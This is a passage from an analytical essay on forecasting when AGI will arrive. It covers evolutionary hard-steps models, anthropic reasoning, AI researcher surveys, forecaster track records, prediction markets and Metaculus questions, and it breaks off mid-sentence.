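In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about half the Sun's expected lifetime to appear on Earth. He argued that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star lasts, so most planets never produce it, and the few that do usually produce it late. If it usually evolved much faster than stars burn out, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a strange coincidence, because biology and stellar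 physics have little to do with each other.

In his model, evolution must pass through several hard steps in order, each of which would on average take longer than the planet stays habitable. Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953 to describe how tumours arise from a series of mutations, according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021).

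Robin Hanson explained the model's main result with locks. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about the people who succeed. For them, the three hardest locks all take about the same time, perhaps 15 to 20 minutes each. This would still be true if one of those locks normally took a million years. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how hard each hard step was from how long it took on Earth.

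Timing is more informative about the number of hard steps. If a planet stays habitable for a time T and completes n hard steps, the chance that it finished them by time t is

(t/T)^n

Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligent life requires seven hard steps, 21% of the planets where it evolves would get there as early as Earth did. With twenty steps, 1.2% would, and with a hundred, less than one in a billion. So evolution could have needed a few enormous strokes of luck, but probably not hundreds. Carter first proposed one or two steps, assuming that Earth would last as long as the Sun. He proposed a larger number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) because estimates of Earth's future had become shorter.

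The model also implies that the hard steps were spread fairly evenly through Earth's history. Suppose there were five, and the last was the appearance of humans. The chance that at least one of the other four fell in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5%. The chance that at least one fell in the 560 million years since our common ancestor with octopuses is about 41%. So the model makes a long run of hard steps in recent human evolution improbable, but a hard step somewhere in the evolution of brains is quite possible.

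Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, fixed the number of steps and asked how improbable each was. Because they knew so little beforehand, they spread their probability evenly over orders of magnitude, up to an average wait of 10^19 years per step. With two steps, the origin of life and the origin of intelligence, they began with 42% of their probability on rates that would give a planet like Earth more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. After they accounted for the dates and corrected for the selection effect, between 3% and 7% remained with two steps, and less than 0.3% with four.

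Those figures depend heavily on the longest wait they allowed. The dates count against very fast steps but fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as a wait of a trillion trillion years, so the final probabilities for slow steps mostly reflect the starting ones. In a three-step version with a maximum wait of 40 billion years, a tenth of the final probability would fall on rates that give intelligence more than a 10% chance of evolving. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues thought such a low maximum unreasonable. They also acknowledged that self-indication would reverse their conclusion.

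### Whether there were any hard steps

Carter's argument assumed that if intelligence evolved easily, there was no good reason for it to arrive late. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that geologists know of several such reasons. According to the version published in 2025, people cannot live permanently with less than about 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also could not evolve until there was enough oxygen. If conditions on the planet determined the timing, humans could have evolved late without being improbable.

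Mills and colleagues also question the main sign that a step was hard, that it seems to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. For example, the ancestor of plants acquired its photosynthetic machinery by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long regarded this as a unique event. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species are known in its lineage, which could easily have vanished without trace. A successful species can also prevent repeats by occupying the niche first, as humans may have done to Neanderthals. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it.

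Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts the delays but still argues for hard steps. Adding 1.5 billion years of waiting for the planet to change reduces his best estimate from four steps to two or three, including the appearance of humans. His other candidates are photosynthesis that releases oxygen and the origin of complex cells. Telescope observations may eventually help decide between the two views. If there were no hard steps, many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen-rich atmospheres, while Watson expects astronomers to find almost none.

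Much of this dispute doesn't matter for AI, because the relevant steps are the ones that produced brains like ours. Engineers have electricity and computer chips, so they don't need to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell. Even if intelligent life is extremely rare because cells are hard to evolve, AGI could still be fairly easy to build.

Watson counts humans as an improbable step because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. This is weak evidence that the step was hard. If the conditions for such a species last for another billion years, humans appeared about a third of the way through the period when they could have, which is unsurprising whether or not the step was hard.

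*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. In both cases, the code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter depends on the code, so the two had to develop together. If this is right, one of the hardest steps in evolution produced abilities close to those AGI needs. But AI developers don't have to repeat that step from scratch, because they already have human language, a huge amount of text, and people who can check whether a machine has understood.

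### People who ask about AI timing

Gott's reasoning gave a much shorter wait for AGI when applied to the growing number of people who ask about AI timing than when applied to the years since 1956. The strength of that argument depends partly on which of the two rules we use.

Suppose the number of people asking doubles every seven years. If AGI is fifty years away, about 50 times as many people will have asked by the time it arrives as if it is ten years away. Under self-sampling, being one of today's askers is therefore about 50 times as probable if AGI is ten years away as if it is fifty years away. A forecaster who initially thought fifty years was 20 times as probable as ten would now favour ten by about 5 to 2.

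That factor of 50 depends on several assumptions. If the number of new askers stays at today's level, the factor falls to about 3. Under self-indication it disappears, through the same cancellation as in the coin toss. The number of people in exactly our position today is the same whether AGI is ten or fifty years away, so our existence favours neither date.

The choice of reference class matters too. The best-known argument of this kind, the Doomsday argument, estimates when humanity will end by taking everyone who will ever be born as the reference class. Brewer and colleagues accept a version in which doubling the number of people in a possible future halves its probability relative to the starting estimate. They estimate that about 50 billion people have been born so far, so Gott's reasoning would give an even chance of at least another 50 billion births, which would take nearly four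 centuries at about 130 million a year. Brewer and colleagues note that broader reference classes give later dates for the end.

A reference class can also end for reasons other than the event we care about. *A Meta-Doomsday Argument* notes in a section heading that the argument "predicts the end of the reference class, not the end of the world". People might stop asking about AI timing because they lose interest or a government bans the research. *The Meta-LW Doomsday Argument* (2025), a parody, applies the method to mentions of the Doomsday argument on the forum LessWrong. It counts 44 mentions in 16 years, predicts that they will most likely continue until about 2041, and concludes that AGI is a long way off and we can relax.

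One objection in *The Meta-Anthropic Argument*, an online discussion, is that nobody can draw a random sample from all humans, past and future, because the future ones do not exist yet. Brewer and colleagues answer that nobody needs to draw one. A game-show contestant can give each of three doors a one in three chance of hiding the prize without believing that anyone placed it at random.

People ask about AI timing partly because AI systems have become impressive, so a forecaster who counts the growing interest as evidence and then updates on those systems counts much of the same evidence twice. Treating ourselves as random can also favour late dates, as in the argument Karnofsky considered that a randomly chosen century is very unlikely to be the most important one. The factor in the argument from askers could be anywhere between 1 and 50, and no observation could narrow that range, so the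 argument is too weak to change a forecast.

### From difficulty to dates

The evolutionary record suggests that once simple nervous systems exist, fairly sophisticated intelligence can evolve without extraordinary luck, although the step from there to human intelligence might require it. This affects the earlier models' estimates of the probability that AGI is impossible and the amount of computation that would almost certainly be enough to build it. Neither estimate has much effect on the models' forecasts for the next ten years.

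Becoming certain that AGI is possible would raise the central calendar-year forecast only from 2.3% to 2.6%. At the other extreme, suppose that brains like ours evolve on only one in a trillion planets that have simple nervous systems. Repeating evolution reliably could then take a trillion times as much computation, which would move the log-uniform model's upper limit from 10^41 to 10^53 FLOP. The same 80% probability would cover 32 orders of magnitude instead of 20, and the ten-year forecast would fall by a little less than half, from between 6.5% and 18% to between 3.6% and 10%.

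We also can't learn from evolution how quickly engineers work. Leonardo da Vinci studied birds in about 1505 because he hoped to build a flying machine. He was right to take them as proof that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but the Wright brothers didn't make their first powered flight until almost four hundred years later.

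## Expert surveys as a base rate

Evolutionary history is little help in judging how quickly engineers work, so many forecasters use surveys of AI researchers. These surveys give much higher starting probabilities than the models built from past failures. Answers to the largest survey imply about a 25% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task within ten years, compared with 3% to 5% for AGI under Davidson's central weights. But answers to its question about occupations, rather than tasks, imply only about 7%.

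### How answers become a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The survey received 2,778 responses, and 1,714 people answered the main question about timing, which was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore jobs that need a human by definition, such as jury service, and to consider whether the machines could exist, not whether anyone would use them. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a forecaster who thinks a large war is likely should lower the survey's probabilities a little.

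Each person gave three points on a curve, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within sixty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points, then averaged all the curves. If three researchers' curves give 5%, 20% and 65% for 2036, the pooled probability for that year is 30%.

An average like this doesn't show how much people disagree. A pooled 10% could mean that everyone gave 10%, or that one researcher in ten gave 100% and the rest gave 0%. The individual curves in this survey varied widely.

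The pooled curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. To get a forecast for the ten years after 2026, we need the points in between, and we need to allow for the fact that the machines have not arrived yet. A constant chance of about 2.8% a year fits both published points well, since it gives 11% after four years and 50% after 24. With a constant annual chance, years without success don't change the forecast for the next ten, so the calculation is simple:

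chance within 10 years = 1 − 0.5^(10/24) = 25%

For twenty years it gives 44%.

### Asking about tasks or occupations

The survey asked another 774 respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their pooled forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The same method gives a 7% chance within ten years and 14% within twenty.

The two questions should have similar answers. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The probability for occupations by any given year should be at least as high as the probability for tasks, but by 2047 it is about 16% for occupations and 50% for tasks. Different people answered each question, so no individual researcher has to be inconsistent, but the two results cannot both be good estimates.

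Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022. They offer several possibilities:

- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted.
- People asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles.
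- Some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

The later dates deserve more weight if concrete examples help people notice real obstacles, but the earlier dates are better evidence about AGI if respondents were actually predicting adoption. The survey data can't be used to determine which explanation is right, so a forecaster should use both sets of dates.

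### Asking for years or probabilities

A smaller change in wording also made a large difference. Half the respondents received probabilities, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take to reach them. The others received periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and estimated the probability for each. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines that outperform humans at every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. If the annual chance is constant, those answers imply chances of 33% and 18% within the next ten years.

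Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the survey gives them equal weight. The 2047 date therefore combines the answers of two groups whose estimates differed by 17 years because the question was worded differently.

Framing effects can be far larger when people have little idea what a sensible answer looks like. In a related study that Grace and colleagues describe, college graduates gave estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The lower estimates came when the question included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible about AI, but wording alone can easily change a survey's ten-year forecast by a factor of two.

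### How the answers have moved

The survey has included the same two questions since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first wave, which had 352 respondents.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

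Between 2022 and 2023 the median forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but researchers from the two original venues answered very similarly to everyone else, so the change in sample probably doesn't explain the shift.

The median for tasks moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, even though GPT-3 came out in that period. It then moved by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Researchers seem to have revised their views suddenly, after the products became famous, rather than steadily as the technology improved.

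Opinion has remained volatile since then. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and said they would need another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Surveys in October 2025 and January 2026 might have produced quite different medians, so a survey's date matters almost as much as its wording.

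The AI author survey ran again in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In the 2023 survey, it was about 2050. On this question, at least, researchers had not become more optimistic after another year of progress.

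### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, tries to follow such changes as they happen. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that regularly surveys computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. The project also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts.

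The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, judged by 2025 standards.
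- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This definition leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost than the AI author survey did. (A footnote in the same post gives a different description, in which the system must beat the top human performance on most non-physical tasks.) A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used an even looser definition, in which machines must do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker.

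The median expert gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2047. Both forecasts assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. Interpolating gives about 15% by the end of 2036 and 33% by the end of 2046. These figures are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

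The table compares these results with those of the AI author survey, using the constant annual chance for the latter.

| Survey question | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: every task, both wordings | 25% | 44% |
| Every task, respondents supplied years | 33% | 56% |
| Every task, respondents supplied probabilities | 18% | 33% |
| Every occupation | 7% | 14% |
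| Forecasting Research Institute: experts, non-physical work | 15% | 33% |

The panel's event also depends on opinion, since it happens when more than half the panel agree that AGI exists. People have disagreed about that even when looking at the same systems, so a cautious panel could recognise AGI years after it arrived.

The institute has had problems with questions of this kind before. It once asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert answered 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, explained the mistake. If everyone is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, the chance that a majority will choose it is zero. The institute corrected its wording. *A major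 flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey, another critique, objected that respondents had to pick one of three scenarios even if none matched their expectations. The question about AGI avoids both problems because it asks for the probability of majority agreement and a date.

The panel also forecast how important AI will be by 2040, which is closer to the question of transformative AI. The forecasts used a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave an average probability of 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, or 35% in total that AI's effect will be at least as large as agriculture's. Superforecasters' total was about 32%.

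The 35% is oddly higher than the 20% for AGI by 2039, since one might expect an effect on that scale to require AGI. This may be partly because the 35% is a mean and the 20% comes from medians. If nine experts say 10% and one says 90%, the median is 10% but the mean is 18%. Some panellists may also think that AI could transform the world without matching professionals in every office job. A probability for AGI may therefore be a poor substitute for a starting probability for transformative AI, even when both come from the same panel.

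### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers invited to the AI author survey took part. If the other 85% were more sceptical, the results would be too high. Suppose the people who replied give a 25% chance for the next ten years and those who didn't would have given 10%. The average for everyone invited would then be about 12%. To reduce this risk, Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague and offered $50 for taking part. They looked for signs of a large bias and found none, but they could not check the opinions of those who never replied.

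An earlier survey shows how much the choice of group can matter. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and 170 replied. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), only 29 of them came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, and this group also had the highest response rate. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than people who build systems to read mammograms.

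In the 2023 survey, neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the dates researchers gave. But those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the rest did. There is no obvious reason why where someone studied should make them better informed about this, so the difference is another sign of how uncertain the answers are.

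### Who has an interest

People who work for AI developers see unreleased models and know their employers' plans, but they also have money and careers at stake. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the developer Anthropic with US adults. It found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

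The 91% is the share of staff who expect the event, so a forecaster should not read it as the event's probability. If all of them had thought the event 60% likely, the share could have been 100%. To provide a starting probability, a survey has to collect each person's estimate of how likely the event is.

The study is more useful for explaining the disagreement. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered in August 2026 and broadly agreed about what AI could already do. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. When the researchers put the answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% among staff and 5.4% among adults. Even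 the staff's median is well below the 30% a year that a tenfold acceleration would require.

Working for a developer could bias staff towards early dates, and so could having joined because they already believed AGI was near. Neither means that they are wrong. Academic researchers have interests too, since excitement about their field brings grants and students, but they are not uniformly enthusiastic. More than half the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). A survey's funder may also have a view. Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's and Cotra's reports, paid for the AI author survey.

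### How accurate past predictions were

The best test would compare forecasts of AGI with the date it arrived, which is impossible until AGI exists. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The alternatives are to check predictions whose deadlines have passed or forecasts on shorter-range questions.

Most of the old AI predictions that people remember were too early. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. But a collection of wrong predictions cannot show how often experts were wrong. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a broader set of 95 dated predictions going back to 1950. More than a third placed human-level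 AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and the experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. This pattern is a reason to distrust individual predictions, because people can attract interest by naming a date 20 years away with little risk of being embarrassed if they are wrong.

On recent short-range questions, forecasters have more often expected AI progress to be slower than it was. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both did badly on whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and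 experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), and it happened that July.

The newer panel also underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test.

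Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The review included Todd's own prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027, and OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median expert gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help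 to, by 2040.

These misses may partly be one mistake counted several times. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and his own forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. Anyone who made the same compromise was likely to underestimate progress in both mathematics and programming. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

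Other reviews found smaller errors or errors in the opposite direction. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviewed a survey of volunteers whose median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their forecasts of 2025 test scores were about right, but they underestimated revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which described AI taking over AI research within about two years. They first estimated that progress on the measures they could quantify was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and raised this to about 75% after adding data up to July 2026.

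Epoch AI's result matters to anyone hoping to find the best AGI forecasters by scoring their predictions of next year's AI test results. Two people can agree about test scores in 2026 and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what high scores will lead to.

### Whether to correct for past errors

Even if experts have been too slow, their errors vary too much to correct their forecasts by the size of a past error. In December 2024, researchers expected AI to solve a famous mathematical problem in about 2054, but it did so in 2026, 28 years earlier. Subtracting 28 years from 2047, the forecast date for machines that outperform humans at every task, gives 2019. Shortening the wait by the same proportion doesn't work either, because AI solved the problem in about one-seventeenth of the expected time, and a similar reduction would move the 2047 forecast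 to 2025.

Other errors were much smaller. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast this measure for the end of 2026. Experts, superforecasters and the public all gave medians of between three and four hours. A model from Anthropic reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed, so the forecasts were again too slow, but by months.

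Correcting a group's forecasts for past errors also assumes that the group will keep making the same mistake. Superforecasters were among the furthest off in Todd's review, but they have since changed their minds more than the experts. In the nine months to spring 2026, their average rating of AI's importance in 2040 rose by 0.39 levels, compared with 0.20 for experts, and their median date for AGI is now slightly earlier than the experts'. Moving their dates even earlier because of errors from 2025 would partly repeat a correction they have already made.

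If progress turns out to be twice as fast as the expert panel expects, the progress it expects in twenty years would take ten, and its ten-year probability of AGI would rise from about 15% to 33%. That adjustment would be reasonable for someone who thinks AGI depends mainly on the abilities that tests measure. There is less reason to adjust for someone who thinks it depends on slower-moving abilities, such as running a long and messy project, because the recent errors were mostly about tests.

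The 2023 survey needs no separate correction, because a forecaster who starts from its 25% still has to account for all the progress since GPT-4. The panel's 15% already reflects the systems of spring 2026, so a forecaster who starts there has much less progress to add.

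## Prediction markets, forecasting sites and asset prices as a base rate

One reason to look for a starting probability in market prices is that traders lose money when they are wrong, while people who answer a survey lose nothing. Another is that prices change daily, while most surveys come out once a year or less.

These sources differ even more than the surveys do. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a fairly demanding version of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 75%, but interest rates on long-term government bonds show little sign that investors expect AI to transform the economy. The forecast and the interest rates concern different events, and neither converts simply into a probability of transformative AI.

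### How the numbers are formed

On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts for real money. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 15 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 30% chance will want to buy it, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the event has a 5% chance will buy the matching "No" contract for 85 cents, which pushes the "Yes" price down.

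Manifold works in much the same way but uses play money. Its traders compete mainly for reputation, so they lose little when they are wrong, and someone who knows better has less reason to correct the price.

On Metaculus, each forecaster spreads probability over possible dates, and the site combines these forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. It scores forecasters on accuracy, but they don't trade, so nobody can move the combined forecast further by staking more.

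The Kalshi prices below come from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, and the Polymarket price from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. The other figures come from Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* and from Metaculus itself.

| Site | Event | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | April 2026 | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030 |
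| Polymarket | OpenAI announces that it has created AGI | 3 June 2026 | 12% before 2027 |
| Manifold | A system meets Metaculus's conditions for full AGI | April 2026 | average year 2036 |
| Metaculus | A system meets the conditions for "weak" AGI | July–October 2026 | median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | A system meets the conditions for full AGI | July–October 2026 | median November 2030 |

The Kalshi prices, read as probabilities, imply that if OpenAI makes no announcement in 2026, its chance of making one is about 13% in each of the following three years.

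### Betting on an announcement

Either real-money contract could pay out without anyone building AGI. OpenAI could announce AGI too early, or build it without calling it AGI. If Google or Anthropic built it first, the contracts could still pay nothing.

The two exchanges also have different rules for determining the outcome. Kalshi uses OpenAI as its source. Polymarket accepts either an announcement by "an official representative of the company" or a consensus of credible news reports, according to the contract text on Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket. Polymarket settles the contract through a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an outcome and others can put up money to dispute it.

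In April 2026, a Yes contract on nearly the same event cost 15 cents on Kalshi and 19 cents on Polymarket. A trader could have bought Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket for 96 cents. If both exchanges settled the same way, one contract would pay $1, for a profit of about 4% in eight months before fees. But if Polymarket counted a statement by OpenAI as a Yes and Kalshi did not, the trader would lose both stakes. That risk helps explain why such gaps can persist.

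The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, treats the September remark by OpenAI's president about "the AGI era" as a claim that AGI exists. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reads it as a claim about a historical period and concludes that OpenAI made no official declaration. Orrery had rated the Polymarket contract's resolution risk as low. But OpenAI's president is surely an official representative, so a trader could have been right about the technology and still have lost money over the meaning of "announce".

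### What Metaculus counts as AGI

Metaculus's questions are closer to what a forecaster of AGI wants to know. A user called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set out the easier one. It requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- Pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the level that would have won the silver Loebner Prize. That contest last took place in 2019.
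- Score at least 90% on a test of resolving ambiguous sentences.
- Score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams.
- Learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms of it in less than 100 hours of play.

Language models can do much harder mathematics than the SAT requires, but developers train them on huge amounts of internet text, which probably includes more than ten SAT exams. So the question could stay open for years because nobody runs the right test on a suitable system.

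*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets harder conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask deliberately difficult questions and can send it images and audio. It must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, answer at least 90% of questions correctly across a wide range of academic subjects, and solve at least 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

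A system could meet all these conditions without changing the economy. It might cost more than the people it could replace, or fail at month-long projects. Davidson's definition of AGI excludes both kinds of system. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on the conditions being too weak, although very few people had traded and the outcome depends on what the question's author feels comfortable calling AGI.

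The median Metaculus forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, and the upper quartile is 11.6%. Growth at those rates would be dramatic, but far below the 30% a year, a tenfold increase, that many writers use to define transformative AI. Only 35 people answered the growth question, compared with about 1,900 for the date of AGI.

The model car requirement, by contrast, makes Metaculus's test harder to pass. Software that could do every office job but could not control a robot would fail it, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would count that software as AGI. The Metaculus date could therefore be too late for someone interested in AI research or office work, and too early for someone interested in economic growth.

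### How the Metaculus dates have moved

Sarma and colleagues note that Metaculus forecasts for AGI have gone from about fifty years away to about five. Since late 2024, the forecasts have moved in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Weak AGI, median | Full AGI, median | Full AGI, middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | January 2032 | 2027–2043 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 | 2026–2038 |
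| Mid-October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 | |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 2028–2045 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 | |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 2029–2041 |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 2028–2036 |

The dates in the first two rows are from archived Metaculus question pages, and Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of the page from February 2026. Between February and October 2025, the median date for full AGI moved later by three and a half years. It then moved earlier by more than two years within a few months of June 2026. A forecaster who took a starting probability from Metaculus in October 2025 would have got a very different answer from one who looked a year later.

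The latest forecast gives a 75% chance of AGI before October 2036. Interpolating between the dates published in the June 2026 forecast gives about 64% by the end of 2036. If the yearly chance of AGI stays at the level implied for 2030 to 2036, the latest forecast gives roughly 90% by the end of 2046.

In April 2026, the Manifold market's forecast was three years later than Metaculus's, although both use the same conditions. Much of that difference may arise because Manifold reports an average year and Metaculus a median. A one in ten chance that AGI takes until 2090 would add several years to the average but hardly affect the median. The Manifold forecast had barely changed since December 2025.

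### When a price is a probability

In 2006 the economist Charles Manski showed that a contract's price can be very different from its traders' average belief. In his model, traders all have the same budget and spend all of it on whichever side looks better to them. Those who give the event a probability above the price buy Yes, and the rest buy No.

Each Yes contract needs a matching No contract. If a fraction f of the traders buy Yes at price p and the rest buy No, then for each dollar in the traders' combined budget, the Yes buyers get f/p contracts and the No buyers get (1 − f)/(1 − p). These are equal only when f = p, so the price is the fraction of traders who think the event's probability is higher than p.

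Under Manski's assumptions, Kalshi's price of 44 cents for an announcement before 2030 implies that 44% of traders think the probability is above 44%. The average belief among all traders could be anywhere between about 19% and 69%. It would be near 19% if those 44% were all just above the price and everyone else were at zero, and near 69% if they were all certain of an announcement and everyone else were just below the price.

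Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders rarely bet everything on a small advantage. In their main model, traders have logarithmic utility, so they bet more when the price is further from their own estimate but never risk losing everything. The price then equals the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. With other plausible attitudes to risk, the price usually stays close to that average.

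This is a good defence of prices for next month's election, but it relies on two conditions that don't hold for a contract on AGI in ten years. Traders must be able to wait for their winnings at no cost, and $1 must be worth the same to them whether or not the event happens.

### Why long contracts mislead

Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived, and everyone agrees that the chance is 50%. Traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere, but a stake in the contract earns nothing. The most they should pay for Yes is

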